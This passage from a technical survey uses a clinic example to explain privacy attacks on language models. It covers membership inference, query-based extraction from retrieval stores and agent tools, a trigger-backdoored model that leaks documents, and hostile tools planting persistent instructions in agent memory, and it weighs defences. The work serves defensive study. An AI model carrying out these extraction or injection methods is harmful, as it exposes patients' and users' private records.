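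Developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting how much each record can change the model at every training step and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. In a test on a simple shopping classifier, Erlingsson and colleagues found that a model trained with $\varepsilon = 1$ was 14% as accurate as the ordinary model, while one trained with $\varepsilon = 10$ was 71% as accurate. These figures do not predict how much accuracy a modern language model would lose. The bound can also be conservative. At a 5% false-positive rate and $\varepsilon = 1$, it allows an attack to find up to about 13.6% of members, but the attack they ran found 5.6%. A stronger attack might have come closer to the limit.

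The clinic should therefore defend against this attack during training. Kairouz and colleagues prove that no computation on a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee, provided the computation does not use the original data again. The guarantee from private training thus covers every later reply, every agent that uses the model, and even publication of its weights. Defences at other layers are less effective. The attacker's query looks like an ordinary letter and the reply looks ordinary too, so a tool gateway has little basis for blocking either. The infrastructure layer could hide the model's probabilities, but some attacks need only the text it generates.

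If the clinic releases a new model every month, the guarantees add up, so twelve models with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each could in the worst case amount to $\varepsilon = 1.2$. The protection covers only what the model learned in training, but an attacker can also test for membership in a knowledge base or an agent's memory, as *MRMMIA* (2026) does.

### Large language models

Shadow training is practical for small models. Each of the smaller image classifiers in the LiRA experiments took about six minutes to train, and the attack used 256 of them. Training hundreds of large language models is impractical for almost everyone. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by training many shadow models at once with shared parts, but most researchers have used weaker attacks that need no shadow models.

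That left it unclear whether poor results on language models were due to weak attacks or to the models themselves. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the strong version of the attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. Each attack used LiRA with 128 of these as shadow models, which they call reference models.

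They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, AUC stayed below 0.7. It did not rise steadily with model size, and was 0.699 for the 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the largest.

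Repeating training data made the attack stronger. Against a 44-million-parameter model, the attack scored 0.620 after one training pass over the full data and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. But most of that gain came at high false-positive rates, where it is least useful to an attacker.

Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. This is a modest result, because half of all the candidates were members. If only 1% had been members, as in the clinic example, about 2.4% of the top-ranked texts would have been members. Membership can also leak when the text itself is practically impossible to extract. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the correctly identified texts with meaningful probability. Even for the text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need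 over 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

### Benchmarks that measure the date

Many studies of attacks on commercial models have reported better results than this. Outsiders do not know what those models were trained on, so researchers often treat texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. An attack can then succeed just because the later texts mention newer people and events. According to Hayes and colleagues, earlier work reported AUCs of about 0.8 on such tests, but similar attacks often barely beat guessing in a properly controlled game. Erlingsson and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2019. If every training image began with a black pixel and every test image with a white one, an attack could separate them perfectly without the model leaking anything.

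The problem affects SimMIA, an attack that Yi and Li (2026) introduced in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* and that needs only the text a model generates. SimMIA gives the model the opening words of a passage, samples the next word several times, compares the samples with the real next word by meaning, and repeats this through the passage. It then does the same with unrelated non-member texts placed before the passage, because these disturb the model's predictions more for members.

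In a test on 120 members and 120 non-members, SimMIA reached an AUC of 0.76 on GPT-5-Chat, 0.87 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.75 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the members were Wikipedia texts about events in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members were about events in 2025. A model would predict the older texts better even if it had learned about the events from other sources. The experiment shows that an attacker can collect a signal from text alone, but not how much of that signal comes from membership.

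Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by attacking the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Training a tokenizer takes little compute, so they could build realistic shadow versions and control the training data for each. The attack reached an AUC of 0.771. It identifies whole datasets, such as the posts of a web forum, so it would not help someone looking for Ana's letter.

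### Fine-tuned models

The clinic's own model is a much easier target than the general model it started from. Fine-tuning typically uses far less data and passes over it several times. The attacker may also be able to download the original model and see what the clinic's training changed, without training anything.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) makes that comparison only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Tokens that both models predict correctly reveal little about membership. Where the fine-tuned model is wrong, fine-tuning on the text still tends to raise the probability of the right token, even if another token remains more probable. The attack divides the total increase in log-probability at those positions by the total decrease. It runs each model once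 per text.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three passes and tested 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the same collection. The attack found 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. This is close to the rate in the example of 10,000 people, where about 40% of the attack's flags would be right. At a 0.1% false-positive rate it found 14.0% of members, and about 59% of its flags would be right. Taking $\delta$ as zero, the differential-privacy bound shows that a true-positive rate of 66.3% at a 1% false-positive rate rules out any guarantee with $\varepsilon$ below about 4.2.

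The method of fine-tuning made a large difference. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added ones. On a collection of news articles, Ilić and colleagues found these shares of members at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee protection. On a different news collection, the attack identified 46.7% of members in a LoRA-tuned Llama-2-7B.

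Having the original model helps the attacker. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked fine-tuned diffusion language models, which can fill in many missing words at once. Their attack had average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 on two models with the original model for comparison, and 0.609 and 0.638 without it. A clinic that builds on a public model can't withhold the original, but it can decline to return token probabilities, which both of these attacks use.

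*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. The clinic could also check its exposure before release by calculating this ratio, without running an attack.

### Models trained on agent logs

A developer might also fine-tune a model on an agent's logs to teach it how to use the clinic's tools. That could put records into the training data that nobody chose to include. The log of Ana's request may repeat her details in the visit summary, the calendar entry and the message to the billing agent. Once the model has been trained on those details, access rules on the patient database no longer protect them.

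Such repetition probably makes membership easier to detect, since one pass over the logs covers Ana's details several times. It also makes a differential-privacy guarantee for single log entries too narrow, so the developer would have to treat everything about one patient as a unit. An attacker seldom has an exact log entry to test, but tool calls follow fixed formats, so someone who knows Ana's doctor and appointment time might be able to reconstruct one.

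These are inferences from other kinds of model. A search found no published tests on models fine-tuned on agent logs. The closest evidence is in *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Jev, made by the company TypeSafe, answers questions by choosing from allowed answers and giving probabilities, and an agent can use it to select tools or filter retrieved passages. The researchers tested membership inference on NanoJev, a small local stand-in whose training data they controlled, and not on the official service.

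They trained a second NanoJev as a shadow model and used its confidence on known members and non-members to build a classifier. The target had learned three customer-service tasks from 1,000 records written by GPT-4o. For each task, they tested 200 members and 50 non-members:

| Task | Accuracy | AUC | Members found at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a support team | 64.6% | 0.553 | 1.9% |
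| Detecting a cancellation request | 73.3% | 0.746 | 22.4% |
| Rating an issue's severity | 61.2% | 0.623 | 3.7% |

Always answering "member" would have been right in 80% of cases, which beats the attack's accuracy on every task. Wang and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead here and put more weight on the other two measures, on which only the cancellation task shows a clear signal. Random flagging would find 5% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, so at that threshold the attack did worse than chance on the other two tasks.

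Even the cancellation result is uncertain. With 50 non-members, a 5% false-positive rate amounts to two or three records. GPT-4o wrote the non-members separately, with different scenarios and wording, so the attack may have partly detected a difference between two batches of text. Randomly splitting one batch into members and non-members before training would have removed that doubt.

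## Experiments on retrieval knowledge bases

A clinic can leak patients' letters from its knowledge base even if it never trains a model on them, because the search puts the letters into the model's context.

Attackers can use text extraction to recover what the documents in a retrieval knowledge base say, or membership inference to test whether it contains a document they already have. Membership inference uses the same rules and error rates here as it does for training data. *E-MIA* (2026) treats membership inference on a knowledge base as a separate risk because it targets the retrieval collection rather than the training set.

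*Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks* (Fu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven membership attacks on Llama-2-7B, both fine-tuned and with retrieval. Retrieval lowered the attacks' success by nearly 10%, which suggests that it is the safer way to give a model new knowledge. However, most of these attacks look for traces of training, such as a low loss, and attacks designed for retrieval have worked much better.

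### From commands to ordinary questions

The early extraction attacks told the model to repeat its context. In *The Good and the Bad* (2024), Zeng and colleagues built each query from two parts. One part mentioned a topic so that the search would retrieve passages about it, and the other told the model to repeat everything it had been given.

Such commands look nothing like a patient's question, so a filter can often catch them. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a few examples and asked it to separate natural queries from attempts to probe the context. It flagged 92.8% of the requests in Zeng and colleagues' style. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged only 13.4% of them, about the same rate as for ordinary medical questions (12.6%). A clinic relying on a general-purpose detector could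 therefore miss most of these attacks.

Later in 2024, researchers automated the process. RAG-Thief, by Jiang and colleagues, uses each answer to write the next query. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) runs a similar loop with an open-source model and chooses queries to cover as much of the knowledge base as possible. Both attacks still work only if the model reproduces its context. In a later test on medical dialogues, with no defences in place, RAG-Thief had a success rate of 48%, and the text it recovered scored 0.53 for overlap with the stored passages, where 1 is a perfect copy.

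That test comes from Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, who introduced an attack that gives no commands at all. Their Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack (IKEA) asks questions that any user might ask. The attacker needs to know only the store's general topic, which is usually public, and proceeds as follows:

1. List concepts related to the topic but different from one another.
2. Ask an ordinary question about one of them and save the answer.
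3. Avoid concepts similar to those that led to refusals or irrelevant answers.
4. After a useful answer, move to a new concept that is close to the answer but far from the question. Start again elsewhere when the answers begin to repeat.

For a question $q$ and its answer $y$, the fourth step chooses

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w}\; s(w, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(w, y) \ge \gamma\, s(q, y)$$

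where $s$ measures similarity in meaning and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The condition keeps the new concept near material that the store is known to hold, and the minimisation pushes it away from what the attacker has already asked. At the clinic, a question about dizziness might bring an answer that mentions heart monitors, and the attacker would ask about those next.

Wang and colleagues report that, even with filters on both questions and answers, IKEA extracted over 91% of text chunks with a 96% success rate. They call the 91% figure extraction efficiency. It is probably not a share of the whole store, because their medical store had about 112,000 rows, far more than a limited number of queries could return. A substitute system they built from the extracted material answered test questions nearly as well as the original.

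IKEA recovers knowledge rather than exact wording, so it avoids filters that compare answers with the stored text. According to *RAGLeak* (2026), copied text is faithful but easy to detect, while a paraphrase may leave out or change important details. A paraphrase is good enough for a company that wants to build a rival medical assistant, but may not be for someone who wants Ana's exact dose.

*RAGLeak* avoids the trade-off by assuming a more powerful attacker who supplies the language model. The model behaves normally until a query contains a secret trigger, and then writes out the retrieved documents in encoded form. A filter that looks for wording shared with the documents would presumably miss this output. The clinic would have to check where its model came from, although limits on what the search returns would still apply.

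### Telling stored text from general knowledge

An answer can mix retrieved details with information from the model's training, so the attacker may not be able to tell which sentences came from the knowledge base. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, put the same question to the target and to a language model with no documents. Their software splits both answers into sentences and scores how similar each of the target's sentences is to its closest match in the other answer. Another model then adjusts the score, because "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" have similar words but opposite meanings. A low score suggests that the sentence came from the knowledge base, and a trained classifier makes the final decision.

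In one answer about heart failure, a general sentence on treatment scored 0.84, while a sentence about one man's poor heart function scored 0.38. With 30 queries per store, the method identified 93.6% of the sentences that came from a medical store and 95.7% of those from a store of company emails. It identified 80.0% in a store that mixed many subjects. There, the attacker started with no knowledge of the contents and used early leaks to refine later questions.

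These percentages count sentences in the answers. Each query retrieved three texts, so 30 queries could reach at most 90 of the more than 100,000 medical dialogues, or less than 0.1%. Chen and colleagues also trained the classifier on sentences they had labelled by checking the retrieved texts, which an outsider cannot see. A real attacker would have to train it on another system and might get worse results. Chen and colleagues also count anything from the store as private, including public facts about the Kashmir conflict.

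One tested defence rewrites answers, replacing exact values and identities with general terms. It cut the private share of answers from 48% to 9% on the medical store and from 46% to 16% on the mixed one. But it removes details that legitimate users need. A cardiologist who asks for a patient's heart function would learn only that it is reduced.

RAG-Thief's 48%, IKEA's 91% and the 93.6% for sentence identification measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found that differences in experimental settings make attacks and defences hard to compare across the field.

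### When an agent stands in between

These experiments send the attacker's question more or less directly to the search. An agent first chooses a tool and then writes the tool's arguments. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, studied how far these steps protect the data behind a tool and developed an attack, ToolSiphon, to get around them.

Suppose the clinic's assistant can search both an archive of past consultations and a library of medical guidelines, and the attacker wants records from the archive. The agent might search the library when asked about headaches. Even if it searches the archive, it may shorten a long description of symptoms to "headache", so many different questions return the same few records. Zang and colleagues call the first obstacle tool-selection uncertainty and the second tool-argument compression.

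ToolSiphon handles the choice of tool by finding phrases that fit the target better than its competitors. It gives each phrase $c$ from the target's description $d(T^*)$ a score:

$$m(c) = \text{sim}(c, d(T^*)) - \max_{g} \text{sim}(c, g)$$

where $g$ ranges over phrases from the descriptions of related tools. "Medical advice" fits both of the clinic's tools and scores low, while "past consultations" scores high. If the attacker cannot see the other descriptions, a language model invents some plausible ones, which Zang and colleagues call shadow tools.

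The attack gets around the shortening of arguments by collecting short, specific items from earlier answers, such as names, identifiers and field values, and using them in new questions. The name of a rare condition is more likely to reach the search intact than a paragraph about pain, and it can lead to records the attacker has not yet seen.

Zang and colleagues tested this on an agent with ten tools, two of which were related to the target. The target was a RAG store, a structured database or a search engine, with two datasets for each. Every store held 200 records, and the attacker had 200 queries and saw only the agent's final answers. The average results were:

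| Attacker's knowledge of the other tools | Source records recovered | Match in wording | Match in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has their descriptions | 74.3% | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| Has no descriptions | 66.3% | 76.7% | 85.5% |

The best competing attack, a version of IKEA given the same information about the tools, recovered 47.0% and 42.2% of records and found few new ones after 50 to 70 queries.

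The two techniques solve different problems. On three of the datasets, the attack recovered 16.7% of records with neither technique, 29.0% with only the phrases, 56.7% with only the collected items and 68.7% with both. Without the phrases, the recovered text matched the originals poorly because it included material from other tools.

Allowing one query per record favours the attacker. When Zang and colleagues enlarged the stores but kept the 200 queries, coverage stayed steady up to 500 records and fell at 700 and 1,000. The same 200 queries would expose a far smaller share of a clinic's 100,000 records, although the method doesn't limit how many queries an attacker can send.

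Without defences, ToolSiphon recovered 82% of the medical records and 59% of the emails when it had the other tools' descriptions. Blocking words such as "copy" and "repeat" lowered this only to 77% and 58%. Instructing the agent to refuse extraction requests worked better, reducing recovery to 58% and 42%. A model that judged the intent of each query also reduced extraction but could not prevent it, because the purpose is apparent only from the whole series of questions.

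### Entitled to every answer but not to the collection

Access control limits extraction more reliably than filters do. The data store checks who is asking and removes forbidden records before the search, so the model never receives them and no wording of the question can extract them. In another experiment, Zang and colleagues divided each store into three membership levels and enforced the limits in the software behind the tool. The attack recovered no records above the attacker's level, but it still recovered an average of 69% of those within the permitted levels.

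The reason is easy to see if $A$ is the set of records a user may read and $V_j$ is the set that answer $j$ reveals. Access control guarantees that

$$\bigcup_{j=1}^{n} V_j \subseteq A$$

For Ana, $A$ is her own file, so extraction gives her only what she could have requested openly. For a subscriber to a medical reference service, $A$ is the entire collection, so the guarantee protects none of it from extraction. The subscriber may read any entry but has no right to copy them all and open a competing service. Similarly, a doctor may be allowed to look up any patient at the clinic, but not to take every patient's history to a new employer. Access control does not prevent either kind of copying, because it checks one record at a time and each record is permitted.

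Many tools lack even this protection. Zang and colleagues examined the documentation of 4,626 tools that supply knowledge to agents. For 56.2% of them, the documentation described no control finer than access to the whole tool. Because a tool may have undocumented controls, they also inspected the code of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, and found no check on individual records, fields or users in 76.2%. To add one, the clinic would have to record who may read each document and pass the patient's identity through the agent to the tool, because the check fails if the agent searches with its own all-purpose login.

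Protecting a whole collection requires limiting the total number of records an attacker can retrieve, most simply with a rate limit. If each query returns at most $k$ records, $n$ queries can reveal at most $nk$. With three records per query and 20 queries a day, an attacker would need at least 17 days to copy 1,000 records. This may discourage a competitor or give the clinic time to notice. But the limit also slows busy staff, and an attacker with several accounts can make several times as many queries.

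A coverage limit caps how many different records a user can see. It tracks the actual harm more closely, since a doctor can return to the same 50 patients all year without reaching the limit. Zang and colleagues call for defences that consider cumulative exposure but did not test one. Their comparison with ordinary use shows that the limit could be hard to set. On the medical tool, 200 ToolSiphon queries recovered 82% of records, while 200 questions from a medical examination recovered 41% and a thousand recovered 53%. In a store of 200 records, a permanent limit of 100 would stop the attack at half the records but would eventually block the honest user too. The clinic would also have to keep a history of what each person has read, which is itself sensitive.

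Neither limit does much against someone who is interested in a single document.

### Testing whether a document is present

Early membership attacks, like early extraction attacks, were direct. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) showed in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* that a suitable prompt could make a system reveal whether a passage was in its store. In tests by Naseh and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged every query of this kind. It also flagged 92.8% of queries from another attack, which blanks out words in the document and asks the system to fill them in.

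Naseh and colleagues' own method, the Interrogation Attack, relies on natural questions about details. Suppose Ana's former partner has a copy of her letter and can put questions to a clinic assistant that searches all patients' records. The attack would work like this:

1. A language model reads the letter and writes a one-line description of it, along with 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it.
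2. A second model answers the questions with the letter in hand.
3. The attacker puts each question to the assistant, with the description in front so that the search will find the letter if it is there.
4. The attacker compares the two sets of answers.

If the assistant gets $c$ of the $n$ questions right and says $u$ times that it does not know, the score is

$$S = \frac{c - \lambda u}{n}$$

The attack subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each "don't know" because such answers are strong evidence that the letter is missing. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an assistant that answers 27 of 30 questions correctly and says "don't know" to one scores 0.88, while one that answers 16 correctly and says "don't know" to eight scores 0.40. The attacker sets the threshold using similar documents known to be absent.

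The experiments used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, drawn at random from the same collection after the removal of near-duplicates. This avoids the difference in dates that spoiled many tests on training data. The table gives the share of members found at three false-positive rates, with the word-filling attack for comparison:

| Collection | Answering model | At 0.5% | At 1% | At 5% | Word-filling attack at 1% |
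|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medical) | Phi-4 | 70.6% | 89.7% | 98.0% | 26.5% |
| NFCorpus (medical) | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 50.7% | 76.1% | 37.0% |
| TREC-COVID | Phi-4 | 27.9% | 51.9% | 84.1% | 29.0% |
| TREC-COVID | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 29.2% | 51.3% | 47.8% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific) | Phi-4 | 82.6% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 58.8% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific) | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 67.2% | 88.0% | 79.8% |

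The results vary widely with the answering model. On Llama, the word-filling attack beat the Interrogation Attack on two of the three collections at a 1% false-positive rate, but only because Naseh and colleagues ran it without a detector. GPT-4o flagged just 1.2% of the Interrogation Attack's questions, and Lakera Guard flagged 5.0%.

Many of the errors arise because a model can answer questions about published research without seeing the document. Private letters might therefore be easier targets, since a model should not be able to answer questions about them without seeing them. However, the attacker must already have the document. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most private stores, but it is realistic for a former partner or an employer who once received a sick note.

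The attack costs less than two cents per document. Testing one letter takes 30 questions, which few rate limits would prevent, but testing 10,000 letters would take 300,000. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) further reduces the number of questions needed per letter, as its title indicates. Access control works better than rate limits against this attack because, if the assistant searches only the former partner's own records, Ana's letter can't affect any of the answers.

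### Correcting for similar documents

A system usually retrieves several documents, which makes it harder to tell from the assistant's answers whether Ana's letter is in the knowledge base. Other patients' letters may lead the assistant to the right answers even if hers is missing, or to wrong ones even if it is there.

Attacks on training data face a similar problem with records that any model can easily predict. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) showed that adjusting each score for the record's difficulty greatly reduces false positives. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to retrieval in *DCMI*. Their method, differential calibration, corrects for the influence of other documents rather than for difficulty.

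Their attack asks a yes-or-no question to check the target text and measures the probability of "yes". For a question $q$ and the closest document $d^*$, this is roughly

$$P(\text{yes} \mid q) \approx p(d^* \mid q)\, p(\text{yes} \mid q, d^*) + \epsilon$$

The first factor is the weight of the closest document, and $\epsilon$ is the combined influence of the others. The attacker alters a few words to make a second question $q'$ and subtracts its score from the original's. This removes most of $\epsilon$, which the alteration hardly changes. The probability drops sharply if $d^*$ is the target text itself, because the altered question no longer matches it, but changes little if $d^*$ is only similar. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.45 would suggest that the target is a member, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.66 would not.

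The attack reached an AUC of 0.974 and an accuracy of 94.35% against a system built on the Flan-T5 model. In that test, the attacker could see the output probabilities and already had part of the knowledge base, perhaps 1,000 documents. The attack's success rate was at most 74% on two real platforms, Dify and MaxKB.

Even the higher accuracy is less useful for searching a long list than it seems. If the error rate is the same for members and non-members, the false-positive rate is 5.65%. In a list of 10,000 people that includes 100 members, the attack would correctly flag about 94 people and wrongly flag about 559, so only 14% of its flags would be correct. On the same list, 48% of the Interrogation Attack's flags would be correct, based on its result on NFCorpus with Phi-4 at a 1% false-positive rate.

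### Reducing a document's influence on the answer

When access control can't exclude a document, the system can try to make the document's presence harder to detect. Fu and colleagues propose a defence that uses three models. One answers with the retrieved documents, another answers without them, and a third reads both answers and writes the final reply. The third model also receives the loss of each answer and instructions to avoid copied phrases and signs of unusual confidence.

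Fu and colleagues report that this improves resistance to membership inference by up to 526% for retrieval, compared with earlier defences. That figure can't be the reduction in the attacks' success, which couldn't exceed 100%. The results for a fine-tuned model are easier to interpret. At a 1% false-positive rate, one loss-based attack found 13.5% of members without the defence and 2.1% with it. The clinic would pay for three model runs per question and wait longer for each reply.

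They did not test the Interrogation Attack, and their defence seems unlikely to stop it. The attack needs only correct answers, so the score stays high if the third model keeps the facts from Ana's letter. If the model drops those facts, the knowledge base no longer serves its purpose.

Differentially private retrieval involves the same conflict but makes it measurable. It adds randomness so that no single document can affect an answer much. In Zang and colleagues' tests, this reduced extraction from RAG stores, but it does not apply to the other kinds of tool and may worsen answers to legitimate queries. Chen and colleagues did not test it against their attack, but they expect that a strict guarantee would degrade specialised answers, while a loose one, with $\varepsilon$ of 10 or more, would leave enough signal to exploit.

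The differential privacy guarantee also weakens with every question. If each answer has $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the 30 questions of an Interrogation Attack can add up to $\varepsilon = 3$ in the worst case. With $\delta = 0$ and a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker could then find up to $e^3 \times 1\% \approx 20\%$ of members. After 200 questions, $\varepsilon$ could reach 20, and the bound would no longer limit how many members the attacker could find. The system would have to stop answering a user, or add more noise, well before that.

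This makes differential privacy a poor fit for Ana's question about her own appointment, because the right answer depends entirely on one record. It better suits shared collections, such as an archive of past consultations in which dozens of similar cases support the same answer. Access control also offers the least protection for these collections.

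## Experiments on agent memory

Staff at a clinic choose which documents go into the knowledge base, but the agent writes its own memory. Any conversation can add to it, so it accumulates details that patients mentioned in passing and nobody decided to keep. A later request can bring these details back into the context, just as a search retrieves a document.

### How an agent writes and retrieves notes

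Some agents save each request in full, along with what they did in response. Others use a language model to condense a conversation into short statements, such as "Ana cannot come on Monday mornings".

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, describe a memory $\mathcal{M}$ as a list of pairs $(q_i, s_i)$, where $q_i$ is a past request and $s_i$ is the agent's solution. A function $f(q, q_i)$ scores how similar a new request $q$ is to each old one. The agent retrieves the $k$ records with the highest scores, a set written $\mathcal{E}(q, \mathcal{M})$, and the model reads

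$$C \,\|\, \mathcal{E}(q, \mathcal{M}) \,\|\, q$$

where $C$ contains the agent's standing instructions and $\|$ means that one text follows another. The number $k$ is the retrieval depth.

The function $f$ can compare wording, for example by edit distance, which counts the character changes that turn one text into the other. It can also compare meaning. In that case, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers $e$, and $f$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

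$$f(q, q_i) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_{q_i}}{\|e_q\|\,\|e_{q_i}\|}$$

Neither rule depends on who made the old request. If all the clinic's patients share one memory, a stranger who asks about Monday appointments can pull Ana's note about her counselling group into their own session. The stranger then only has to get the model to repeat it. If each patient has a separate memory, the stranger's search never reaches Ana's notes.

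Developers have a reason to pool memories across users. EHRAgent, a research agent that writes code to answer questions about health records, retrieves past requests and their solutions as worked examples. A doctor's past question can help the agent answer a colleague's new one, but it may also name a patient.

### Extraction from a shared memory

Wang and colleagues introduced MEXTRA, an extraction attack in which the attacker types requests like any other user and sees only the output. The attacker tries to collect as many past requests as possible.

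Each attacking prompt has two parts. One specifies that the attacker wants the retrieved records, because a vague request for the whole context tends to return the agent's instructions instead. The other asks for the records in a form the agent normally produces, because an agent that writes code or operates a web page may not give ordinary chat replies. The attacker also varies the prompts to retrieve different records.

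The attacker knows what the agent is for and may have worked out whether the memory search compares wording or meaning. Knowing which it compares helps the attacker vary the prompts.

The researchers attacked EHRAgent and RAP, a web-shopping agent, each with 200 records in memory. Thirty prompts extracted 50 records from EHRAgent (25%) and 26 from RAP (13%). Repeated retrieval of the same records limits both totals. EHRAgent retrieves four records per prompt, so 30 prompts bring up to 120 records into its context, but many are repeats.

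Huang and colleagues adapted both agents for their own experiments and varied the retrieval depth and the size of the memory. They also used 30 prompts:

| Agent | Records in memory | Records retrieved per prompt | Different records extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 200 | 2 | 34 |
| EHRAgent | 200 | 4 | 55 |
| EHRAgent | 200 | 6 | 68 |
| EHRAgent | 100 | 4 | 45 |
| RAP | 200 | 1 | 25 |
| RAP | 200 | 3 | 57 |
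| RAP | 200 | 5 | 83 |
| RAP | 100 | 3 | 55 |

Retrieval depth had a much larger effect than memory size. Tripling the depth on EHRAgent doubled the number of records extracted, while doubling the memory added only ten records on EHRAgent and two on RAP. The attack also extracted more records on RAP when the search used edit distance (57) than when it counted shared words (43).

MEXTRA's attacker prepares the prompts in advance. The attack in *ADAM* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates what kinds of data the memory contains and uses entropy to choose each query. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is high when many outcomes seem about equally likely, so it can show where the attacker still has the most to learn. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack as mapping the memory step by step, with each reply shaping the next query.

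Lyu and colleagues tested the attack on EHRAgent, RAP and ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and reported success rates of up to 100%. An attempt can succeed by extracting only some of the records, so a 100% success rate does not by itself mean that the attack extracted every record in the memory. Wizwand's online table of published results, *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)*, ranks ADAM above MEXTRA on EHRAgent for all four models it lists, but its scores are too poorly defined to be read as the share of the memory extracted.

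### Newer models and old prompts

Newer models may refuse requests that older ones obeyed. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested MEXTRA-style prompts on five models from early 2026. It used 560 test cases, each with a private item, such as a phone number or bank account number, in the model's context. The prompts recovered nothing from Claude Opus 4.6, even with five attempts per item. On GPT-5.4, they recovered 20% of items on the first attempt and 54% within five. On the other three models, they recovered at most 12% within five attempts.

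These tests did not involve searching a shared memory, so the percentages are not comparable with the 50 and 26 records from the original attack. The tests do show that success depends heavily on the model.

Refusals are not a dependable defence, however, because a model that withholds an item such as a phone number may still reveal it in an altered form. Cui and colleagues' own attack gets the model to do this, and the attacker then recovers the original with at most 20 guesses. Within five attempts per item, the attack succeeded for 80% of items on Claude Opus 4.6 and 94% on GPT-5.4.

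### Separate memories and hostile tools

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Isolated but Exposed* that production systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 tie each memory to one user's identifier. This defeats attacks like MEXTRA, but a hostile tool can still extract a user's notes because it runs during that user's session and the agent searches memory on the user's behalf.

Many agents automatically search their memory using each new piece of text they receive, including tool results. If a tool returns text about health, the agent may retrieve Ana's health notes and include them in its next call to that tool. A hostile tool supplier can exploit this by returning text that includes an instruction to pass the notes on.

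Gao and colleagues found two obstacles to doing this on a large scale. First, the instruction interferes with the search because the agent embeds it together with the topic the attacker wants to explore. Repeating the same instruction makes the queries more alike, so even topics as different as health and finance retrieve overlapping notes. Second, agent platforms commonly stop after 5 to 20 tool calls per request, and the attacker has to wait until a user needs the tool.

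Their attack, also called SPORE but unrelated to Cui and colleagues' attack, deals with both problems by making the instruction persist. The tool delivers the instruction once, and it stays in the agent's record of the current session. Later tool results contain only topics, which the attacker selects so as to reach unexplored parts of the memory. Near the limit on calls, the tool leaves text in the agent's memory that restarts the extraction during a later request. Researchers have also planted lasting instructions in the memories of commercial assistants.

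In simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, the attack extracted 80% of the records when users could trigger the tool without limit, and 47% with 20 triggers. If users sign in to the tool, the supplier can also link the records to named people.

Separate memories are still worthwhile because they reduce the possible attackers from every user of the service to the suppliers of tools that Ana's agent uses. The clinic could reduce the risk further by searching memory only with Ana's own words, because Gao and colleagues' attack depends on a tool result influencing which notes the agent retrieves. But the agent might then miss a useful note, such as an old preference that a calendar result makes relevant.

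### Testing for a single note

Ana's employer might already suspect that she attends a counselling group and only want to confirm it. *MRMMIA* adapts membership inference to this case by testing whether a candidate statement, rather than a document, is in the agent's memory.

Notes are harder to test for than documents because they are short and often overlap. For example, an agent may have notes that Ana avoids Monday mornings and once mentioned counselling. If an attacker asks whether she goes to a counselling group on Mondays, the agent could reasonably answer yes even if it has no note about the group. The question also supplies the detail the attacker wanted to test.

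The MRMMIA attack asks the agent to supply the details and explain how it knows them:

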